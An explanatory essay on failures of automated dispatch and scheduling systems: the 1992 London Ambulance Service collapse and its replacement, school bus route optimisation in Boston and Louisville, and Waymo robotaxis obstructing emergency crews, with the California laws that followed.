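The Independent reported that week that the failure "was said to have cost between 10 and 20 lives". NUPE, a union representing ambulance staff, said that the untested computer had led directly to deaths. MPs described cases to Parliament, including that of a woman with a heart attack who waited 45 minutes for an ambulance and died after her husband drove her to hospital.

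The inquiry reported that coroners had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991, and that none had blamed the service for a death. This count starts almost a year before the launch, so it may include many cases unrelated to the new system. It also ends in early 1993, when some inquests may not yet have taken place.

The inquiry's finding means that the figure of 20 deaths has no official support, though later writing has repeated it. *Safety failure*, a text on the website of Cambridge University's computer science department, says that the collapse "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives" and cites the inquiry in its next paragraph. The finding leaves open the possibility that the delays caused deaths, since it can be hard to establish that a seriously ill patient would have lived if help had come sooner.

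### The replacement

The service had removed its conveyor belts for the launch, so when it returned to paper it had to employ people to carry forms across the control room, according to McGrath's *The Golden Circle*. Call volumes rose, and the room became crowded and noisy. In June 1994 an eleven-year-old girl, Nasima Begum, died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second public inquiry criticised weak management, poor distribution of staff and an almost complete lack of modern technology.

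The first inquiry had advised the service to automate in stages, beginning with call taking and printed forms, then giving human allocators reliable information about vehicles. Automatic proposals should come last, initially only as suggestions to allocators. Call takers should not send ambulances themselves until everyone trusted the proposals.

The replacement, CTAK (for "call taking"), covered only the first stage. Work on it began in April 1995. Call takers entered details on a screen and looked up addresses electronically, but people still chose which ambulances to send. A parliamentary committee urged the service to consider buying a complete system, but the IT director preferred to build a smaller one in-house that he knew he could deliver. He first had the control room rewired and the emergency telephones replaced.

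Control room staff tried out prototypes and asked for changes. One of them recalled discovering that "we really can say what it is that we want". The service was also more willing to delay the start, which it moved from September 1995 to January and February 1996.

The inquiry had wanted ambulance crews to share ownership of any new system, but the designers ignored it in this respect. The IT director restricted the project to about 300 control room staff, and the crews did not know when it would start. Leaving them out would have been reckless in 1992, when the computer depended on crews pressing the right buttons. It did little harm to CTAK's data because CTAK required no input from them.

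In 1995 the service reached an average of 16 percent of emergencies within eight minutes and 74 percent within 14. By the last quarter of 1996, those figures had risen to 36 and 91 percent. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to CTAK, because the service also received extra money, built a new control room and worked on its staffing.

The service later automated dispatch again, but it still needed a manual alternative. By 2009 its computer was alerting the nearest ambulance automatically. When the computer failed for nearly two hours on a Saturday night that March, staff used radios and maps, as Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) reported. In June 2011 the service tried to replace CTAK with CommandPoint, but the changeover went badly and staff worked on paper until they could switch CTAK back on. According to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012), the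 service then ran three successful tests with real emergency calls before switching permanently at 3 a.m. on 28 March 2012.

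## School bus routing in Boston and Louisville

A school district sets its timetable months ahead, so families have time to read the plan and reject it, whereas a dispatch computer decides in seconds. Families in Boston rejected a plan in December 2017, after a computer model proposed new school start times. In Louisville, Kentucky, a plan from a company linked to the Boston researchers took effect in August 2023. Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m. on the first day, according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*.

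### Start times and bus numbers

One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. Suppose three schools each need ten bus trips. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start far enough apart for each bus to make three trips, it needs ten.

Boston had staggered its schools in this way since 1990, with start times of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years, but the district never enforced this. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, and transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. Staff still planned the routes by hand.

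*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* recounts that the district launched a national competition in the winter of 2016 to find a better method, and that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the team's software, which assigns students to stops within walking distance and generates several sets of routes for each school, some with a few long trips and others with more but shorter ones. It then picks one set per school so that buses can move easily from one school to the next, since the cheapest routes for one school may tie up a bus that two others need. In simulated districts, having just two sets to choose from reduced the number of buses by 20 percent.

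With the existing start times, the software's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. To ease the transition, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, and saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Changing the start times as well could reduce the fleet to 450. But with 125 schools and, say, ten permitted times for each, there are 10^125 possible timetables, far too many to test. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore score pairs of trips. If g minutes pass between the end of one trip and the start of the next, the pair's cost is

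−(T − g) / T

where T is the longest gap at which the pairing is still useful. If T is 30, a gap of 10 minutes has a cost of −0.67 and a gap of 30 has a cost of 0. The program looks for the timetable with the lowest total, adjusting a few schools at a time while the others stay fixed. Used alone, this formula left too few schools at the early and late times, so the team added a reward for spreading them out.

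### What the timetable was meant to achieve

From 2016 the district consulted the public on its aims and settled on four: fewer high school students starting before 8:00 a.m., fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00 p.m., good schedules for schools with many special education students, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to pursue all four fairly.

The model represents each aim as a penalty for giving a particular school a particular time, and the program minimises the weighted sum of those penalties. The district chooses the weights. Other conditions are constraints. For example, large neighbouring high schools could not finish at the same time, because crowds at nearby public transport stops might be unsafe.

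The method can also measure fairness between two groups of schools:

(average cost in group 1 − average cost in group 2)²

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the fairness term is 0.16. It is zero if both averages are 0.2 or both are 0.6. The term is therefore the same for equally bad times as for equally good ones, and the program selects the good ones only because of its other terms.

The district had also asked parents and school staff to score every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0. The district gave parents' answers twice the weight of staff answers.

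Rescaling stops people who give high scores to everything from dominating the result, but it discards how strongly each person feels. A parent who gives 8:30 a 7 and 7:15 a 1, because she would lose her job if school started that early, ends up with the same two rescaled scores as a parent who gives those times a 5 and a 4.

Families and staff tended to favour start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but disagreed widely even within a single school. Bertsimas and colleagues report that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The dollar figure looks high as an annual cost, since the district saved about $100,000 a year per bus. The district decided that the average satisfaction score meant little and relied on its broader aims instead.

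### The protest

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose one that would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 a.m. from 74 percent to 6 percent. The share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 p.m. would have fallen from 33 percent to 15 percent. The district expected to free as much as $18 million for classrooms. Start times would have changed for at least 68 percent of high school students.

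In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy that all future timetables should follow the district's aims. After some families protested the proposed times, the district delayed them to allow more work on the weights and constraints. It later shelved the changes, though the researchers continued to improve its bus routes, according to K-12 Dive.

One explanation for the protest is that the model left out things that mattered to parents. None of the four aims counted the hours between a young child's dismissal and the end of a parent's working day, so an earlier finish could count as an improvement even if the family then had to pay for two more hours of childcare. The survey asked which times people preferred, but Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that it could not show whether work schedules led families on different incomes to prefer different times.

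The four aims also did not account for the value of an established routine. The method can add a penalty for moving a school from its current start time, and the researchers explored this option with the district. Parents who had arranged jobs, childcare and siblings' schools around the old timetable had good reason to want it included.

The other explanation is that the old timetable was unfair and the people it suited defended it. Economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30, although research that Bertsimas and colleagues cite suggests that early starts harm them more. A rotation would have shared out the bad times, but it never happened. Bertsimas and colleagues also argue that a district that cannot change its whole timetable may make piecemeal changes that favour the most vocal and best connected schools.

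They also found that elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. This was not clearly a privilege. Parents may like a late start, but it also leads to late finishes, which the district was trying to reduce for young children.

The high school figures show that the timetable was unequal, but not that the protesters were the people who benefited from it. Showing that would require knowing which schools or income groups they came from, which Bertsimas and colleagues do not say. The first explanation of the protest has better support, because the gaps are visible in the aims themselves and such a large change would have disrupted families at every income level. Bertsimas leans towards a third explanation, that parents could not see past their own case. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see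 the big picture," he said when the team became finalists for a 2019 operations research award, according to K-12 Dive.

The old timetable was unfair, which complicates the obvious remedy of penalising every schedule change in the optimisation. A uniform penalty would protect the routine of a parent with a carefully arranged working day, but it would also preserve the early starts of disadvantaged teenagers. The district could set a lower penalty for changes that correct an inequality, but it would have to defend that choice in public.

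The protest was a blunt override because it kept the old start times at every school, including those whose students would have gained an hour of sleep. Schools with more disadvantaged students had also returned fewer surveys, so officials knew less about what their families wanted. But the protest stopped the new timetable before it took effect, and the district kept the savings from better routes.

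A district can also help teenagers get more sleep without changing school hours. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) notes that social costs make later starts impractical in many districts, and proposes shorter bus rides instead. A student whose ride is 20 minutes shorter can leave home 20 minutes later, and the family's working day stays the same.

### Three changes on one day in Louisville

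Bertsimas started a company, Dynamic Ideas, to develop school transport software, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. In 2021, Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville, hired the firm, which was operating as AlphaRoute. The district was short of bus drivers and wanted a plan that needed fewer.

Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The district had 770 bus routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's final plan used 567 buses. That is a reduction of about a quarter, whereas Boston began by removing fewer than half of the buses its software calculated it could spare.

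The district had considered changing start times at a few schools in August 2022, but instead introduced new start times, routes and a new school choice plan together on 9 August 2023. The choice plan let families in West Louisville choose a school near home. It addressed an inequality, since a 2020 report to the school board said that 94 percent of students of colour had to leave their community for school, compared with 6 percent of white students.

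The choice plan also let current students stay at their old schools until they moved up to middle or high school. Staff told Prismatic that the community might have rejected the plan without this provision. But it meant that buses had to serve the old and new boundaries at the same time. District leaders estimated that the choice plan alone would need another 100 routes.

### Thirty seconds at a stop

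AlphaRoute asked the district to fill in a form with its objectives and limits. The district guessed at several answers, marking them with question marks, and AlphaRoute then entered tighter values.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
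| Arrival before dismissal | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60-minute target, extended because of the driver shortage | 70 minutes, or 90 to magnet schools (specialised schools open to the whole district) |

For a run with 10 stops and 60 students, loading takes 20 minutes under the district's figures and 10 under AlphaRoute's. If the district's guess was right and the bus has no spare time between runs, it falls another 10 minutes behind on each run.

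| School on the bus's morning | With a 5-minute arrival margin | With a 15-minute arrival margin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 minutes late | 5 minutes early |
| Second | 15 minutes late | 5 minutes late |
| Third | 25 minutes late | 15 minutes late |

The Boston team had known that a delay on one trip could carry over to the next. Partly to prevent this, it required buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school started, though unloading might take only three.

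On 9 August, lateness in Louisville grew in much the same way. Among arrivals with location data, 45 percent were late for schools starting at 7:40, 74 percent for those starting at 8:40 and 82 percent for those starting at 9:40. Some of these arrivals may have been wrongly recorded as late, because the district had not properly set up the zones around its schools in the tracking software, but Prismatic thought it unlikely that all of them were.

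The district had asked for efficiency that would improve students' experience, including less crowded buses and shorter rides, but AlphaRoute's notes began with "reduce bus count" and did not mention crowding or ride length. The form had no question about students in wheelchairs, who take longer to board.

Another setting let buses collect students up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some district staff said they had meant this for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute's plan used it widely. An optimiser does not reserve a permitted delay for exceptional cases unless the delay is also penalised. When Prismatic examined the routes in early 2024, 335 of 1,429 afternoon assignments sent one bus to two or more schools that finished at the same time, so the bus had to be late for at least one of them even in perfect traffic.

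The plan gave most routes a different pattern in the afternoon than in the morning, which AlphaRoute expected to reduce the number of buses needed by about 10 percent. The district had permitted this, although it noted on its form that keeping elementary students on the same bus both ways would make it easier to use its tags, which presumably helped staff put each child on the right bus. The change made the day less predictable for small children and for anyone looking for them. The buses also drove 45 percent more miles in December 2023 than a year earlier, though the choice plan may explain part of the increase.

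Louisville's timetable had three main start times and six minor ones. In Boston's simulations, extra start times had reduced the fleet by 1 or 2 percent. Prismatic found only 17 Louisville buses that used the minor times to serve four or five start times in a morning. One delayed bus that holds up the next school can easily cancel a gain that small.

### Missing stops and missing tests

The district expected the first routes in March. AlphaRoute delivered them on 10 July and a final version a week later, about three weeks before school began. The company says it delivered a finished plan in May and that the district then asked for a new one with new data (Louisville Public Media, 2024). Prismatic replied that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them so staff could check stop locations.

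According to Prismatic, the July plan overlooked two schools and left about 1,500 students without stops. It also required some children to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that AlphaRoute called the claim about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop. But an AlphaRoute representative had told Prismatic that the July routes were only meant to be "about 80% complete", which is hard to reconcile with the company's denial.

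Both sides agree that district staff added about 5,000 stops afterwards, half of them in the morning. AlphaRoute says that nobody updated the travel times on some of those routes or adjusted the later trips of the same buses. The 2,500 morning stops average fewer than two for each of the roughly 1,490 morning runs in Prismatic's data. If each stop took three minutes, including the detour, a bus would still be 15 minutes behind by the end of its third run. Staff had to add stops for children who had none, but each addition changed a schedule that had no slack.

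Transport staff were the people most likely to spot these problems, but they had little part in the planning. A 2020 state audit had recommended involving the transport department in decisions about school choice, yet the district mostly left it out of the route planning too. The department's coordinators saw the routes in mid-July and then worked 35 days straight to repair them. Under an earlier year's calendar, staff finished most of the routing by early July and drivers had several days in August to simulate their runs. In 2023 the drivers had little time to test the routes, WDRB reported.

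Several days before school started, Louisville's district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. They could have delayed the start of school or kept some of the old routes, but they went ahead with the new plan. Parents could not reject it as Boston parents had rejected theirs, because the district did not publish the stops and routes until 24 July.

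The district also had no adequate fallback for a child who did not come home. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that one mother still did not know where her five-year-old was when the district's help line closed at 7 p.m., and she called the police. A principal told Prismatic that a bus had left 40 students half a mile from their daycare centre. After the first day, the district closed its schools for a week.

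### Model or rollout

Some of these faults would have remained even with a perfect launch. A bus cannot collect from two schools at once, and more practice would not have made 30 seconds enough at a busy stop. The plan also provided seats for every student eligible for a bus, because the district had no reliable count of how many rode. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has slightly more eligible students and a larger area, used ridership data and ran 519 buses with three start times. Louisville might have carried its students with fewer buses and more slack.

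The rollout was also flawed. Delivering late, excluding transport staff and leaving the stops unadjusted would have damaged even a good plan. Introducing three reforms at once also made it harder to tell which one was causing trouble.

Buses kept running late after the launch, which suggests that the design mattered at least as much as the rush. In January 2024, five months later, Prismatic watched morning arrivals at 12 schools and saw at least one late bus at 10 of them. The driver shortage may explain some of this, but the district had bought the plan to cope with that shortage, so the plan failed at its main task if it worked only with a full staff.

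### After the first day

In spring 2024, Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that district managers had accepted all but one of the audit's recommendations. They rejected the advice to name someone to oversee each outside contract, saying the district already did this. They also said staff had been working on new routes since August 2023.

For 2024–25 the district changed its start times again and stopped running buses to magnet schools. Prismatic had called that cut drastic, according to WDRB. Board member James Craig told WHAS11 that the district did not have enough staff to transport every student who wanted a bus. The cut freed drivers for other routes, but it could also keep students out of magnet schools if their families could not drive them. A count of late buses would not show this effect, because it leaves out cancelled routes.

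The delays also affected students unevenly. Louisville Public Media (2024) calculated that students lost 2.4 million minutes of teaching to late buses in October and November 2023, and that Black students accounted for nearly half of that time. U.S. Department of Justice investigators reached similar findings. The choice plan was meant to treat Black students more fairly, but its planners worked without a limit on how many buses it could require.

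## Robotaxis and emergency services in the United States

A robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to recognise an ambulance and make room for it, or request help from remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many robotaxis to request help at once that staff could not keep up. Stationary robotaxis then blocked streets that ambulances and fire engines needed.

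The cars belonged to Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, which shares a parent company with Google. By the end of November 2026, California had put one emergency law for driverless cars into effect, passed a second, and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

### The blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police had to direct traffic.

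Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also request confirmation from remote staff before it crosses. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller power cuts. This time, cars across the city met dark signals within the same few hours, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

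Some cars waited at the edge of a junction and others in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing. One resident saw five at the traffic light outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and that the city's emergency crews moved at least two. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

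SFCTA also puts the number of stalled robotaxis at "over 1500", but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had only about 1,000 in San Francisco. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counts stoppages rather than cars, since one car could stall at several junctions where the traffic lights were out. 1,500 separate cars would have been half of Waymo's national fleet of about 3,000. The figure of 1,000 may also have been out of date or excluded cars from neighbouring towns.

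Waymo points out that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but with 1,000 cars, that is only about seven crossings each. If the 1,500 were separate stoppages at dark signals, the fleet stalled once for every four or five successful crossings. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a stoppage lasted 30 seconds or an hour.

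### How remote staff become overloaded

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a car advice or confirmation while the software keeps driving. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). The agents do not steer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a separate Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle.

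The figure of 70 does not show how many people were on duty during the blackout, and at the March hearing Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned seven companies, wrote that they had refused to disclose how often their cars request remote assistance.

An example with invented figures shows why the frequency matters so much. If N cars each ask for help once every T minutes, and each request takes s minutes to answer, then

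people fully busy = N × s / T

Suppose there are 1,000 cars and each request takes a person half a minute to handle. If each car asks once every five hours, the requests keep fewer than two people busy. If dark traffic signals make each car ask every ten minutes, the requests keep 50 people busy.

If 20 people are on duty, about twelve times as many as an ordinary day requires, and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can answer 40 requests a minute. After each answer, a car drives for ten minutes before it has to send another request, so only about 400 cars are moving at any moment. The other 600 are stationary, and each waits about 15 minutes for an answer.

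As happened with London's exception messages in 1992, the backlog can generate more requests, because a waiting robotaxi may block the cars behind it and cause them to request help too. If each moving car then requests help every five minutes instead of every ten, only 200 of the 1,000 are still driving.

Hiring 50 people in case of a power cut would be expensive. Waymo instead began sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If each car then asked only once an hour, eight or nine people could handle the requests. But this removes a human check when the streets are most confusing, so it is safe only if the cars were usually right when they asked for confirmation. Waymo has the records to show this but did not include them in its account of the blackout.

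### Explanations for the stalled cars

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and left the cars out of contact. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, added two possibilities. The cars' software might have rejected the advice it received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. In an account published three days after the blackout, Waymo blamed a backlog. This is consistent with Smith's second possibility, but a shortage of staff would also explain the backlog.

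Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answer requests matters. If car A is stuck behind car B and A's request came first, answering A takes 30 seconds and moves neither car. Staff would need a map of which cars were blocking which, but a system that treats every car as a separate case gives them only a list.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's problems during the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble. This criticism seems fair, because a company can stop accepting passengers when its queue of unanswered requests passes a set length, even if it does not understand the cause. Suspending service early would have kept more cars from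 stalling, though it would not have rescued those that already had.

The blackout also showed a weakness in the cars' fallback state. Engineers generally program a driverless car to stop when it is unsure, which is reasonable for one car on a quiet street. The industry usually classifies these cars as level 4, meaning they can reach a safe state without human help. Smith argues that a car may not deserve that classification if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

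Remote advice can also fail if the car accepts bad advice. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but Markey's office (2026) notes that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California had passed a law on these problems in 2024, but its main duties began only on 1 July 2026. Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to companies whose vehicles run without a human operator on board. Each company must have a telephone line for emergency officials, and a remote operator who knows where all the company's vehicles are and what they are doing must answer it within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also carry a two-way voice device that connects an official standing beside it to an operator within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one response to the city's staff had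 taken almost an hour.

The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it "or" make it move as the official directs. The law could be clearer about whether a company needs all three powers. A police officer may want a car to stay still, but a fire crew whose exit it is blocking needs it to move. An ordinary remote assistant at Waymo can't make the car move, so the call has to reach the Event Response Team. If a car has controls that let someone on the spot drive it away, the company must also give police and firefighters access to those controls and training in how to use them.

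An official can also keep the whole fleet out of an area with an emergency geofencing message. The message identifies a place, for example by street address or coordinates, and gives an initial duration, which the official may extend. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area.

The law sets no time by which the last car must have left the area. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that companies and others objected to draft regulations that went beyond the statute. The DMV then changed its definition to refer to issuing the direction.

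At 25 miles per hour, a robotaxi covers about 4,400 feet in two minutes, so one that was most of a mile from a fire could reach it before the company had to tell it to stay away. Cars already inside the area might be stuck behind fire hoses or other traffic, so no company could guarantee to empty a street within a fixed time. But the law could have required companies to tell the official when the last car had left, or which cars were stuck.

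Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may all send these messages. The statute does not specify how a company should check that a message is genuine, but it gives the company 30 business days to prepare after an official gives notice that they want to use the system, which is enough time to agree on a code or a secure connection. The DMV can enforce these rules by refusing to renew or expand a permit if the company does not certify that it complies with the duties on telephone lines, voice devices and manual controls.

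### A courtesy to school buses

The emergency line helps only after someone has noticed a problem. Until then, the car has to interpret the street on its own, and some of the expectations it must meet can conflict.

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. Drivers must also stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software had calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move.

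This explanation comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The fault had led to 12 citations by mid-November 2025 but no collisions. Waymo corrected the software that month in all 3,067 affected cars.

The courtesy rule had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so testing it alone would not have found the problem. The fault appeared when a change elsewhere made the rule apply where a more important rule should have overridden it. Remaining stopped for children is best treated as a constraint, with the courtesy rule used only to choose among actions that satisfy it. The update was a step towards this, since the software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped.

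Waymo's update did not end the violations. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo deployed it. The conflict between the two rules was therefore probably not the only cause.

### Reading an officer's signals

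On 8 May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi came to a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing cars then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, it moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo found that its software did not fully retain an officer's command when something temporarily blocked the view, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

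On 6 November, Waymo finished updating its cars to keep obeying an officer's command to stop when a passing lorry hides the officer, as a human driver would. The software can't retain the command forever, because if the officer walks away and the traffic lights come back on, a car still obeying the last gesture will block the junction. Human drivers usually work out from the other traffic that the officer has gone.

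On the day Waymo finished that update, another of its cars tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes, often to make a gap in which crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

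In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Mack Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him too. He slowed down anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing obviously did not want anyone to overtake. A robotaxi's software may not have been trained on this manoeuvre. If it does not recognise the officer's signal, the situation is just a slow vehicle ahead with free space beside it, which is normally a reason to overtake.

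Remote help is not much use to a robotaxi at freeway speed. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins points to the delay in contacting remote staff, since a car at 70 miles per hour may have only fractions of a second to respond. The car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds at that speed. It also can't safely stop in its lane to wait, as it might on a city street, because the traffic behind could hit it.

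### The federal letter

By the summer of 2026, robotaxis had disrupted emergency responses in several cities. A Waymo drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. In Austin, Texas, another blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting.

On 8 July the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke, cones and flashing lights. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) calls this a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana,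 Waymo's co-chief executive, had used that phrase in 2025 about a Waymo that drove around a stopped school bus.

Morrison's view is more useful to a designer because emergency scenes that a single car may rarely encounter can be common across a fleet. Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week in early 2026. At a hypothetical rate of one emergency scene per 100,000 miles, it would encounter more than 40 a week.

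The letter asked companies to prioritise the problem and to explain their solutions at meetings before the end of the month. It set no performance standard or new penalty. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* noted that NHTSA often opens formal investigations into similar concerns but had not done so here, and that it was loosening other rules for driverless cars at the same time.

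Most of the detailed rules have come from the states. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles and to provide a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. Such a plan helps crews when a car is in their way, but it cannot make the car recognise an ambulance. A federal bill, H.R. 10033, would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars support emergency crews. It is unlikely to advance in the current Congress, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

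### SB 1246

California's governor signed a second law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. It fills a gap that Conklin (2026) describes on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Existing law did not require a company to send anyone when its car crashed or blocked a road, so local emergency crews might have to deal with the car.

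Under the new law, a company must immediately dispatch a "local incident technician" who can drive or tow the car away. If the whole fleet fails, the company must tell local governments the location and condition of its vehicles. It must also acknowledge receipt of each geofencing message from officials within two minutes.

Earlier drafts were stricter. One required a remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician on the scene within 10 minutes, according to a California Legislature analysis. Amendments changed this to one worker for every five vehicles and arrival within 20 minutes in at least 90 percent of cases. At that ratio, 3,000 vehicles would need 600 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70.

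Legal 500's summary of the final law describes a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, but lists no staffing ratio or arrival time. The extra capacity would help if the mobile network were the bottleneck, but by Waymo's account the problem in December was a shortage of answers from remote staff. Whether the duty also covers staffing may depend on how the DMV interprets it.

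A fixed ratio would also have had a drawback, since it requires the same staff for a car that needs help every hour as for one that needs it every week. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticised the April version of the bill as "rigid" and argued for rules based on performance. But a performance rule needs a test, and here it should measure how long cars wait when hundreds request help at once. The state could have companies simulate a city-wide power cut and report the waiting times.

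The first version of the law also required remote assistants to be in the United States. According to Legal 500, the final law applies this requirement to remote drivers. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They appear to be unaffected because they only give advice.

Cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a driverless car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would have qualified, but a 25-minute delay would not, although it could easily be fatal to a patient in cardiac arrest. The threshold gives companies a reason to remove a car within half an hour, but such a patient needs it moved within a minute or two.

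### The freeway restriction

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and its cars were soon entering lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents, Waymos pass ramp closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; the company then restricts freeway driving |
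| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway rides |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280; the company limits where its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Three more Waymos enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways; the company stops freeway rides nationwide |

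The May incidents had a similar cause to the school bus fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car drove between cones because the software ranked the closed lane as less dangerous. The June update improved recognition, raised the priority of work zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

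These changes were not enough to prevent the autumn incidents. The incidents do not establish whether the vehicles still failed to recognise work zones, or recognised them but gave too little priority to avoiding them. If the vehicles failed to recognise the zones, a heavier penalty for entering them could not have fixed the problem.

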